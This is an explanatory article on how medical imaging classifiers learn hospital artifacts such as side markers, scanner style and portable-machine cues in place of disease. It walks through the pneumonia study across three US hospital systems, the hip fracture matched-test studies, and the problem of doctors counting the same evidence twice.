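# Medical imaging models that learned hospital artifacts, and what regulators did about it

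## How an imaging model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

Medical imaging AI is software that uses an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin to estimate how likely a patient is to have a given disease. Developers build most of it with machine learning, in which a program processes thousands of images with recorded diagnoses and adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match them. Some of these models have matched specialists in published tests and then done noticeably worse on images from other hospitals. In a number of well-documented cases, this was partly because the model was responding to things that accompany disease in a hospital's archive but are not signs of it, such as the make of a scanner, a metal token on the X-ray plate, or a tube that a doctor had already inserted to treat the condition the software was meant to detect.

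### Training and scoring a classifier

In most of the best-known cases, which date from 2018 to 2021, the model was a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier that slides small filters across a picture and combines their responses, layer by layer, into a score for each disease. For each batch of training images, the network produces scores, a loss function measures how far they are from the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's millions of settings to lower the loss. The labels are often the only medical knowledge in the process. The loss function doesn't distinguish between a white patch in the lung and a white letter in the corner of the film, so if the letter helps lower the loss, training will push the network towards using it.

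A network may even learn the printed letter more easily than pneumonia, because the letter looks much the same in every image and pneumonia does not. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out that the most common loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the standard training algorithm also favours simple functions.

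The model gives each image a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software flags an image. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases flagged at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Prevalence is the share of cases in a dataset that have the disease.

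Researchers normally hold back some images from training and score the finished model on those. This is an internal test, because the held-back images come from the same hospitals as the rest. An external test uses images from other hospitals.

A model can predict pneumonia better than chance without using any medical information. In an invented example, two hospitals, North and South, each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. North takes sicker patients, and 400 of its images show pneumonia, compared with 100 of South's. The hospitals also use different typefaces for the letter "L" that marks the patient's left side. A model that uses only the typeface, giving every North image a high score and every South image a low one, flags 400 of the 500 images with pneumonia (sensitivity 80%) and correctly gives low scores to 900 of the 1,500 without it (specificity 60%). Its AUC is 0.70 across both hospitals,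 but 0.5 on North's images alone, because they all get the same score.

The hospital here is a confounder, a variable linked both to how the image looks and to how likely the disease is. The typeface predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. It is a shortcut if the model uses it to make its prediction, and a model may ignore a confounder in its dataset. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that models relied on shortcuts to different degrees depending on how strong the confounding was in the training data. They also illustrate a worse case, in which the correlation reverses between training and use. If North and South swapped typefaces, the invented model's AUC would fall to 0.30, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

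Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained CNNs on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer, and got AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. Knees have no plausible link to either habit. The models relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health. Attempts to remove those cues had little success, because the models then used others they hadn't relied on before. If the models had been predicting a plausible joint disease, researchers might well have taken an AUC of 0.73 for a modest discovery.

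### Four kinds of hospital artifact

*In the Picture*, a review of medical imaging datasets (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), describes a taxonomy that separates confounders belonging to the patient, such as age, sex or bone density, from those belonging to the environment. It divides the environmental ones into visible objects and effects of the imaging process. Grouping artifacts by how they got there is more useful for tracing a fault to its source. This gives four kinds, which overlap in practice: marks on the image, traces of acquisition, signs of care already given, and effects of how the dataset was put together.

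Marks on the image are the easiest artifacts to picture, because anyone can see them and they sit in one place. They include side letters, metal tokens, rulers, printed text and the ink that a surgeon draws around a mole. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that depends on a text label. It can get misleadingly high test results while the label is present, then fail badly elsewhere.

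Scanner make, exposure settings and file compression affect the whole image, sometimes in ways people cannot see. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, compare the result to a "style" that each hospital's equipment and protocols give its images. A model can use this style to predict disease because prevalence differs between hospitals; a specialist cancer hospital has more diseased patients than a community one. *RoentMod* (2026) notes that the same thing can happen within one hospital, when intensive care and outpatient clinics produce images that look different and have very different rates of disease. Scanner style is much harder to remove than a letter, which a developer can crop out. Hill and his co-authors found that preprocessing could not simply remove the features behind their bean and beer predictions.

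A model can also learn from signs of care the patient has already received. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so its presence on an X-ray means that someone has already made the diagnosis. The use of a portable X-ray machine is a similar clue, because technicians wheel these machines to the bedsides of patients too sick to travel to the regular machine, and many of those patients have advanced heart disease.

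John Zech's 2018 post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows a CNN using both the patient's heart and clues about the X-ray machine to predict disease. Zech made heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. He divided each X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid and compared the probability of disease that the network derived from each region with the average for the dataset. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the heart region raised the predicted probability, as it should, but so did the printed word PORTABLE and the side marker. For a second patient, X-rayed on a regular machine, the area around the side marker lowered it.

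Zech's pneumonia images were less reassuring. The network gave one image a 5% probability of pneumonia, compared with an average of 1.2%, placing it at the 97.5th percentile. But the lower edges of the image raised that score the most, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. Zech suggested that the framing might identify the scanner or the protocol, but he couldn't confirm this from the heat map, which shows which areas affected the score but not why.

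Unlike the other three, dataset assembly can create a shortcut even when every image is unremarkable. Suppose a team takes its diseased cases from one public collection and its healthy cases from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicts the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examines this problem in collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays. Adding more data may not help, because merging datasets from different sources can itself create shortcuts, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues observe.

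### Why held-out images do not reveal a shortcut

Overfitting occurs when a model learns peculiarities of the particular images in its training set, so that it does well on those images and badly on new ones from the same source. Researchers detect it by testing the model on images held back from training, but this test doesn't detect shortcuts. If the team in the invented example splits its 2,000 X-rays at random, both typefaces will appear in both halves with the same link to pneumonia, and the internal test will again give an AUC of about 0.70. With ten times as many images from North and South, the AUC would be about the same but estimated more precisely.

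Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance dropped to random guessing because it had learned location. Two other rules would also have worked on the original pictures: recognizing shape, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the original source could have distinguished these three rules.

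An external test is therefore much more informative, but it can still miss some shortcuts. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so a model that treats the portable machine as a warning sign may also perform well at a new hospital, as Zech recognised. Geirhos and colleagues count a decision rule as a shortcut only if it fails under changed conditions. That seems too generous for medicine, where relying on a feature that is not a sign of the disease is a shortcut even if it works at other hospitals. The doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows that the patient is gravely ill and wants to know what is in the lungs.

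Researchers can look for shortcuts without data from a second hospital by covering up the relevant anatomy. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from PadChest, a large public dataset, after blacking out a rectangle around the lungs. The models still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple statistical model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray view. CNNs trained on complete images also did better on images without lungs than on images showing only lungs. Masking may account for some of this difference because it can distort features at the lungs' edges, and fluid around the lungs can remain visible outside a tight mask. The pneumonia score is harder to attribute to these effects because pneumonia is an infection of the lung itself.

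The same team ran the test on photographs of the retina, in which doctors examine the optic disc to diagnose glaucoma. AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and either 0.58 or 0.44 with it hidden, depending on the shape of the mask. In this case the test produced the pattern one would hope for, but further experiments showed that the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, affected the models' outputs.

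Once a team has identified a shortcut, fixing it can be simple. The *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives the example of adding many normal X-rays that show tubes, so that a tube no longer predicts disease. But someone must have recorded which images contain tubes, and in general nobody has annotated every feature a model could exploit.

### Who checks

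In the United States, software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption for clinical decision support described in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Diagnostic image software therefore remains a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) also counts software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, so it needs a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU requirements.

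Researchers do not routinely check medical imaging models for shortcuts. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail, sorting them into methods for detecting shortcuts and methods for reducing their influence. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) They concluded that the majority of recent studies neither check for shortcuts nor mention the problem. Papers about shortcuts are a poor sample for measuring how often other studies ignore them, so "the majority" is better read as an informed judgement than as a measured rate. Part of the difficulty is that relevant work is hard to find, because researchers have written about the problem under names as different as artifacts, bias and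 hidden stratification, according to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022).

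## Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems

John Zech's heat maps came from a larger study of how well pneumonia models work on X-rays from different hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier work that had tested whether CNNs for radiology perform as well on images from outside hospitals. They reproduced CheXNet, whose developers had used X-rays from a single hospital and announced the year before that it could detect pneumonia at the level of radiologists.

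Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient care network. The prevalence of pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients, taken at the bedside with portable machines, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. The NIH data did not include this information, but the team thought that many of the NIH patients were outpatients too.

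The researchers trained one CNN on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing, so no patient's images appeared in both the training set and the test set. They kept all the Indiana images for external tests of the pneumonia models.

### A pooled score above both of its parts

The table gives each model's AUC for pneumonia on each set of test images.

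| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the usual internal test, which combined images from the two hospitals. A developer who ran only that test would have reported this figure, but when the team tested each hospital's images separately, the AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

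A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at either hospital because the measure compares pairs of images, one with the disease and one without. In the pooled test set, about 73% of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A model can rank nearly all of them correctly by giving Mount Sinai images higher scores, regardless of what the lungs show. In another 2%, the NIH image has pneumonia and the Mount Sinai image doesn't, so the same rule ranks the pair wrongly. In the remaining 25%, both images come from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital doesn't help. For the pooled AUC to reach 0.931 with such modest scores inside each hospital, the model must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly.

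After external review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that did not use the images. It gave every Mount Sinai X-ray one score and every NIH X-ray another, based only on how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training data. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861.

The published figures are enough to work this out by hand. The baseline has only two scores, high for Mount Sinai and low for NIH. If the high score counts as a flag, the true positive rate is the baseline's sensitivity and the false positive rate is one minus its specificity. A pair counts as one if the diseased image has the higher score and as half if the two scores are tied. Adding up the pairs gives a simple formula for any two-valued score:

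AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

Labeling every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as pneumonia-free would give an AUC of about 0.857 on the pooled test set. The set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 Mount Sinai images and 265 NIH images would show pneumonia, so the rule's true positive rate is 2,869 out of 3,134, or 0.915. About 5,519 Mount Sinai images and 21,797 NIH images would not show pneumonia, so its false positive rate is 5,519 out of 27,316, or 0.202. For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. The result is slightly below the reported 0.861, mostly because pneumonia was more common in Mount Sinai's test images than in its data as a whole, at about 36% judging by the reported accuracy figures.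 The CNN, with about 7 million parameters, scored only 0.07 higher than this rule, which uses only the hospital system and ignores the image.

Even so, a higher score on the pooled images than on either hospital's images doesn't prove that a model learned to use the hospital. The CNN trained only on Mount Sinai images also scored higher on the pooled set (0.862) than on either hospital's images (0.802 and 0.717). It had no NIH images in training, so it could not have learned that pneumonia is rare there. Perhaps Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients were sicker and easier to tell apart from NIH's healthier patients, or perhaps the CNN simply gave higher scores to images that resembled its training data. Pooling images from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates can raise a model's score even if the model has learned nothing about the difference between the hospitals.

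The combined model's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana mainly because it lost the advantage of comparing images across two very different hospitals. It did no worse at Indiana than at Mount Sinai or NIH taken separately, and it had the highest Indiana score of the three models. A fairer internal score to compare with Indiana's would have been between 0.73 and 0.81.

The inflated score would matter if the model were used for screening, which Zech and colleagues simulated by setting a separate threshold for each test set so that the model flagged at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. Its specificity was 70.6% on the pooled images but 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% at Indiana. Of the Indiana images it flagged, 1.3% showed pneumonia, compared with 1.0% of all Indiana images, so a flag barely changed the chance that an image showed pneumonia.

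The pooled sensitivity of 95% is not very reassuring either. It allows about 157 missed cases out of 3,134, of which only about 265 came from NIH. A model could therefore miss more than half of the pneumonia cases at NIH and still meet the target.

### Five cohorts that differed in prevalence

To test whether the CNN was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the two were linked. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals ranged from equal to almost completely one-sided. They kept prevalence equal between men and women so that the CNN could not use sex as a clue. They then trained a CNN on each cohort and tested it on held-out images with the same split and on the Indiana images.

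The second column below applies the formula to these prevalences, to show what a model would score if it used only the hospital.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | CNN, internal test | CNN, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

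When pneumonia was equally common across the training hospitals, the internal and Indiana AUCs were nearly the same (0.739 and 0.732). When pneumonia was concentrated at Mount Sinai, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. A team that chose its training data by internal AUC would have ended up with the model that did worst at Indiana.

The reversed cohorts are the best evidence that the CNN used the hospital as a shortcut, rating pneumonia as more likely in X-rays from whichever hospital had more cases. Moving nearly all the pneumonia cases to NIH raised its internal score from 0.739 to 0.849. If the CNN had simply been responding to sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai, the score should have fallen.

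The evidence of harm at Indiana is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with the interval for the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730). In the most extreme cohorts, one hospital supplied only about 10 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia, so some of the fall in performance may reflect a narrower range of pneumonia images. But the models trained on the four skewed cohorts all did worse at Indiana than the one trained on the balanced cohort, which is what a shortcut would produce.

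The balanced cohort is in effect a test set matched by hospital, since its diseased and healthy cases come from Mount Sinai and NIH in the same proportions. It does not control for confounders within each hospital, such as the choice of machine.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues later looked for the same effect in four public chest X-ray collections, including NIH's (*When More is Less*, 2023). They trained one version of each model on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both versions on images from the two hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, diseased or healthy from either hospital, and reported accuracy for the group that did worst rather than the average. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses (43%). The result is surprising because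 the added images came from a hospital that was also in the test.

In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups that a hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Better recognition of disease would not by itself explain the fall. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, but for pneumonia it brought few improvements and many large drops. Compton and colleagues suggested that pneumonia is harder to detect, so a model gains more by relying on clues to the hospital.

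Equalising prevalence seems an obvious remedy after the 2018 experiment, and Compton and colleagues tried it by discarding images without the disease from one of the two hospitals. The balanced data gave a better model than the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but the model also beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of them. Where adding the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing often made the result worse.

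### What gave the hospital away

A model can use the hospital to predict pneumonia only if it can identify the hospital from the X-ray. To test whether this was possible, Zech and colleagues trained a separate CNN to predict where an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.59%). Detecting pneumonia was far harder, and none of the models for that task had an AUC above 0.815 when tested on a single hospital system.

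Heat maps showed that the strongest clues were in the corners of the X-rays, where radiology technicians place a metal token marking the patient's left or right side. The tokens often differed between hospitals, like the typefaces in the invented example of North and South.

Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the network could also identify the hospital from many other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and calculated how confidently the network could identify the hospital from each region. An average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The regions are not completely separate, because a CNN's later layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Still, the results suggest that the differences between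 hospitals extend across the whole image. The team listed the imaging protocol, later processing and file compression as possible sources.

Compton and colleagues avoided the overlap by cutting out the centre of each image before training. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels from images 224 pixels wide, a CNN identified which of four collections an image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It separated two of the collections from the other two almost perfectly. File format is a plausible reason, since one pair was publicly released as JPEG files and the other as PNG files.

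Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted the same four collections to one format and size, cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners. A CNN still identified the source with 99.28% accuracy. Accuracy was 98.96% with everything removed except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them, and about 89% with only thin white outlines of the organs. Some of this accuracy may reflect real differences between the patients, such as age or build, rather than equipment. But cleaning up the images is unlikely to hide which hospital they came from.

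Compton and colleagues directly tested whether a network trained to find disease also picks up the hospital, which the results above do not show. They used the list of numbers with which a trained network summarises each image before making its prediction. From these numbers, a simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals whose images the network had never received in training, but it could identify the disease with an accuracy of only 70% to 80%. Recent models have a related problem. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models and found that their agreement on which chest X-rays look alike depended more on the source dataset and the direction of the view than on the disease.

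Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the danger. Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. It made no mistakes on 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images. The team couldn't tell from the perfect score how the two groups differed, and found the explanation only when they looked through the images. The wards used machines made by Konica Minolta and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white instead of black, and these images also had distinctive text showing the side and the use of a portable scanner.

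Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so department was a confounder, but a weak one. The formula gives an AUC of only 0.51 for a model that uses department alone, because the prevalences are fairly close and more than nine in ten of the images came from the wards. How much a network gains by recognising a scanner depends on how unevenly the disease is spread between scanners, so the gain can't be judged from the network's ability to recognise them.

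Zech pointed out in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* that the NIH dataset does not record whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, so he could not measure how closely portable X-rays were associated with each disease there.

### Thirty-nine cases and three ways of labelling

Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The confidence interval for the combined model's AUC there is 0.745 to 0.885, a range from mediocre to quite good. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between internal and external scores and found a significant drop in three: NIH to Mount Sinai, Mount Sinai to NIH, and the combined model to Indiana. The other two comparisons also involved Indiana, where the test could have missed a moderate drop.

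The labels are a more serious complication because they came from a different process at each hospital system. At Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and recorded the findings. NIH used a program with handwritten rules to extract them. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a statistical program to label the rest. In a test on 122 of the hand-labelled reports, the program identified 34 of 41 pneumonia cases and correctly labelled 74 of the other 81 reports as negative, according to the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

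Those errors probably don't explain why Mount Sinai had so much pneumonia. The human labellers marked 41 of the 122 reports (34%) as positive, about the same as the program's rate for the whole hospital. The definition of a positive report matters more. Mount Sinai's included reports where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or Indiana. Zech and colleagues thought that either this or the difference in patients could produce large gaps in prevalence. Some of the combined model's gain from recognising the hospital may therefore have come from predicting how reports were labelled, which is of no use to a doctor.

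Labels drawn from reports are also doubtful in newer and larger datasets. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to review images from two of the public collections that Compton and colleagues used. The review included 20 images labelled as pneumonia from each collection, and the radiologists agreed with 15% to 45% of those labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. The sample is small, and pneumonia is hard to see on a single X-ray. But when a radiologist disputed a label for any diagnosis, the original written report was usually consistent with the radiologist's reading, so many of the mistakes must have come from the labelling program. When labels are this unreliable, a fall in AUC at another hospital may partly reflect a change in what counts as pneumonia.

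The study was retrospective and its models were research tools that nobody sold, so no patient's treatment depended on them. Zech and colleagues published their code, and the NIH and Indiana images are public. Privacy rules kept them from releasing the Mount Sinai images, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison that produced the 0.931 result.

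## Hip fracture and the X-ray machine

Zech and colleagues balanced pneumonia cases between two hospitals, which controlled for one confounder. A single hospital system has many more, such as the make of scanner and how urgently a doctor wanted the image. In a follow-up study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues measured how much of a hip fracture model's performance came from 19 such variables (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019).

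The study used 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken at Mount Sinai's hospitals and clinics in New York between 2008 and 2016 on machines from four manufacturers. A program labeled the images from the radiologists' notes and marked only 779 (3%) as showing a fracture. The test set contained 5,970 of the images, including 207 with fractures.

### Reading the scanner from a hip

Five of the variables described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14, which Badgeley and colleagues call hospital process variables, described how the hospital handled the examination. They included the scanner's model and brand, the department, the date, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

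To save time, the team used an existing CNN, trained on everyday photographs, to convert each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, rather than training a whole network on hips. They then compressed these into the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. They fitted a separate simple statistical model to the ten numbers for fracture and each of the 19 variables.

All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for order priority, 0.98 for scanner brand and 1.00 for scanner model. The scanner results are a little less impressive than they look because the team kept only the two most common brands and the two most common models, but the scanner was still far easier to identify than the fracture.

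The team also predicted fracture from the hospital process variables alone. This gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 from the image, and adding the image to the variables did not help. The team left out variables that nobody could have known when the technician took the X-ray, such as how long a radiologist later took to read it.

An elderly person who falls at home will probably go to the emergency department, where a doctor orders an urgent X-ray on that department's machine. Someone whose hip has ached for months will more likely book an outpatient appointment and get an X-ray on a different machine. Before either X-ray is taken, several people have already judged how likely a fracture is, and their decisions affect which machine is used.

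### How to build a matched test set

The researchers could not simply delete the confounders from the images, because the scanner, the patient's age and the fracture all affect the same pixels. Instead, they matched the test set so that cases with and without fractures had the same mix of confounders. A model that relies only on those confounders should get an AUC of about 0.5 on this test set.

The team kept all 207 fracture images from the original test set and used the chosen variables to calculate the distance between each one and every fracture-free image. This distance is the average difference across the variables, with each difference scored from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

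Suppose a fracture image shows an 80-year-old woman who had fallen and was X-rayed on scanner A, and that patients' ages span 80 years. One candidate match is a 72-year-old woman who had also fallen but was X-rayed on scanner B. Age contributes 0.1 to the distance, sex and fall contribute 0, and the scanner contributes 1, for an average of 0.275. A 64-year-old woman who had fallen and was X-rayed on scanner A has a distance of 0.05, so she is the better match despite the larger age gap.

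For each fracture in turn, the researchers moved the closest fracture-free image from the pool to the test set, so that it could not be used twice. About half the images in the resulting set showed a fracture. The researchers then scored the fracture model on this set without retraining it.

They built three matched sets this way, plus a random one for comparison. The table combines the published AUCs with false-alarm counts from the study's preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018).

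| Variables matched | Images without a fracture | Wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 209 | 49 (23%) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 198 | 68 (34%) | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 209 | 95 (45%) | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital process variables | 204 | 128 (63%) | 0.52 |

The AUC was 0.78 on the full test set, and the random sample shows that a smaller test set with a much higher prevalence does not by itself lower it. The model flagged 74% to 78% of the fractures in every set, as expected, because the fracture images were the same each time. Only the healthy hips changed. In the last set, they belonged to patients whose records resembled those of the fracture patients, and the model flagged 63% of them. Doctors most need the image for patients like these, because the records alone cannot show whether the hip is fractured.

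Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the model predicted fracture indirectly, through the variables associated with it. The confidence interval for the last AUC (0.46 to 0.58) is consistent with a slight ability to detect fractures, but not a useful one. It is harder to say how much of the original performance came from patient variables and how much from hospital variables. The team did not build a set matched on hospital variables alone, and matching on symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture on the two main scanners. Part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be due to the scanner.

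The design of the model made this result fairly likely. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a thin fracture line. They also chose the ten numbers that varied most between images, whether or not those numbers were related to fractures, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. Only 572 training images showed a fracture. The experiment shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 with almost no ability to detect fractures, but it is weak evidence about how often better-trained models do so.

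### A model that passed

A matched test can also show that a model's performance does not depend on the matched variables. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for a model trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching procedure on the Adelaide test images, the AUC was 0.99 on both a random sample and the fully matched set. Two of the model's developers, William Gale and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, co-authored this re-test.

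The Adelaide team had trained a full network on 45,492 hip images, about 12% of them with fractures. A smaller CNN first located the neck of the femur, the only place where the relevant fractures occur, so that the main network received a close-up of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The labels were also better. The team combined surgical records with radiology reports, and a radiologist then reviewed the cases where an early model's output didn't match the label. This raised the accuracy of the labels from about 95% to over 99.9%.

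Any of these differences could explain why one model passed and the other failed, and the re-test cannot show which one did. Cropping could have helped by removing the side markers, but a close-up of the hip probably still contains traces of the scanner, since Dack and Dai could identify the source of chest X-rays even after cropping them to the lungs. It seems more likely that having many sharp, correctly labelled images of fractures made the fracture itself the best available predictor.

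The Adelaide model's pass on the matched test is less conclusive than the Mount Sinai model's failure, because a matched test can only balance recorded variables, and Adelaide had recorded fewer. If Mount Sinai had recorded only age and sex, its model would have scored 0.76 and appeared sound. The best argument for the Adelaide model may be its high score. At Mount Sinai, even a model that combined the image with the patient and hospital variables reached only 0.91, so it is hard to see how confounders alone could produce 0.99.

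Matching also discards much of the data. The last Mount Sinai set had 411 images, 93% fewer than the original test set. The records didn't list the department for about a third of the X-rays, so the team had to treat "missing" as its own category. They also noted that the largest public collections of medical X-rays don't record scanner details or other hospital variables, so outside researchers cannot run the full test on them.

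Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, used a less wasteful method on two public chest X-ray collections. They drew images at random in proportions that balanced race, age and disease prevalence, and allowed the same image to be drawn more than once. This keeps the test set large, but repeated images add no new information, and the method cannot balance variables that the collection doesn't record.

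A pass means only that the model does not depend on the matched variables. The Adelaide model's developers found other faults in a later audit. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford, where the AUC was still 0.980. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. They considered the model clinically unusable at Stanford without such an adjustment.

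The audit also found six Adelaide images of patients with abnormal bones, some caused by Paget's disease, which disrupts bone structure. The model was wrong on half of these, compared with 2.5% of all 400 images in that part of the study. Six images are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the errors are reason enough to warn hospitals that treat such patients.

### Counting the same evidence twice

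Most imaging software gives its result to a doctor, who also knows the patient's history. If the software has in effect inferred that history from the image, the doctor may count the same facts twice.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 3% of patients who get a hip X-ray have a fracture, and a recent fall multiplies the odds by five, which raises the chance to 13%. The software flags the X-ray of a patient who has fallen, and flags are five times as common among patients with fractures as among those without. A doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by five again and arrives at 44%. But if the software is responding only to signs that the patient came in after a fall, the flag adds no information and the chance is still 13%.

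Badgeley and colleagues simulated this doctor with naive Bayes, a formula that combines two predictions as if they were independent. They compared it with a model trained on the image and the other variables together, which could adjust for any overlap. With the five patient variables, the simulated doctor had an AUC of 0.84 and the joint model had 0.86. Adding the hospital variables raised the AUCs to 0.90 and 0.91.

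These losses are small, and the simulated doctor still did better with the image model than without it (0.84 compared with 0.79 for the patient variables alone). Double counting may not explain the whole gap, because the joint model had all ten image numbers and the simulated doctor had only a final score. But AUC is a poor measure of this harm because it depends only on how patients are ranked. Double counting can make the probabilities far too extreme while leaving the ranking almost unchanged. The doctor in the invented example might rank every patient correctly and still send too many of them for an MRI scan.

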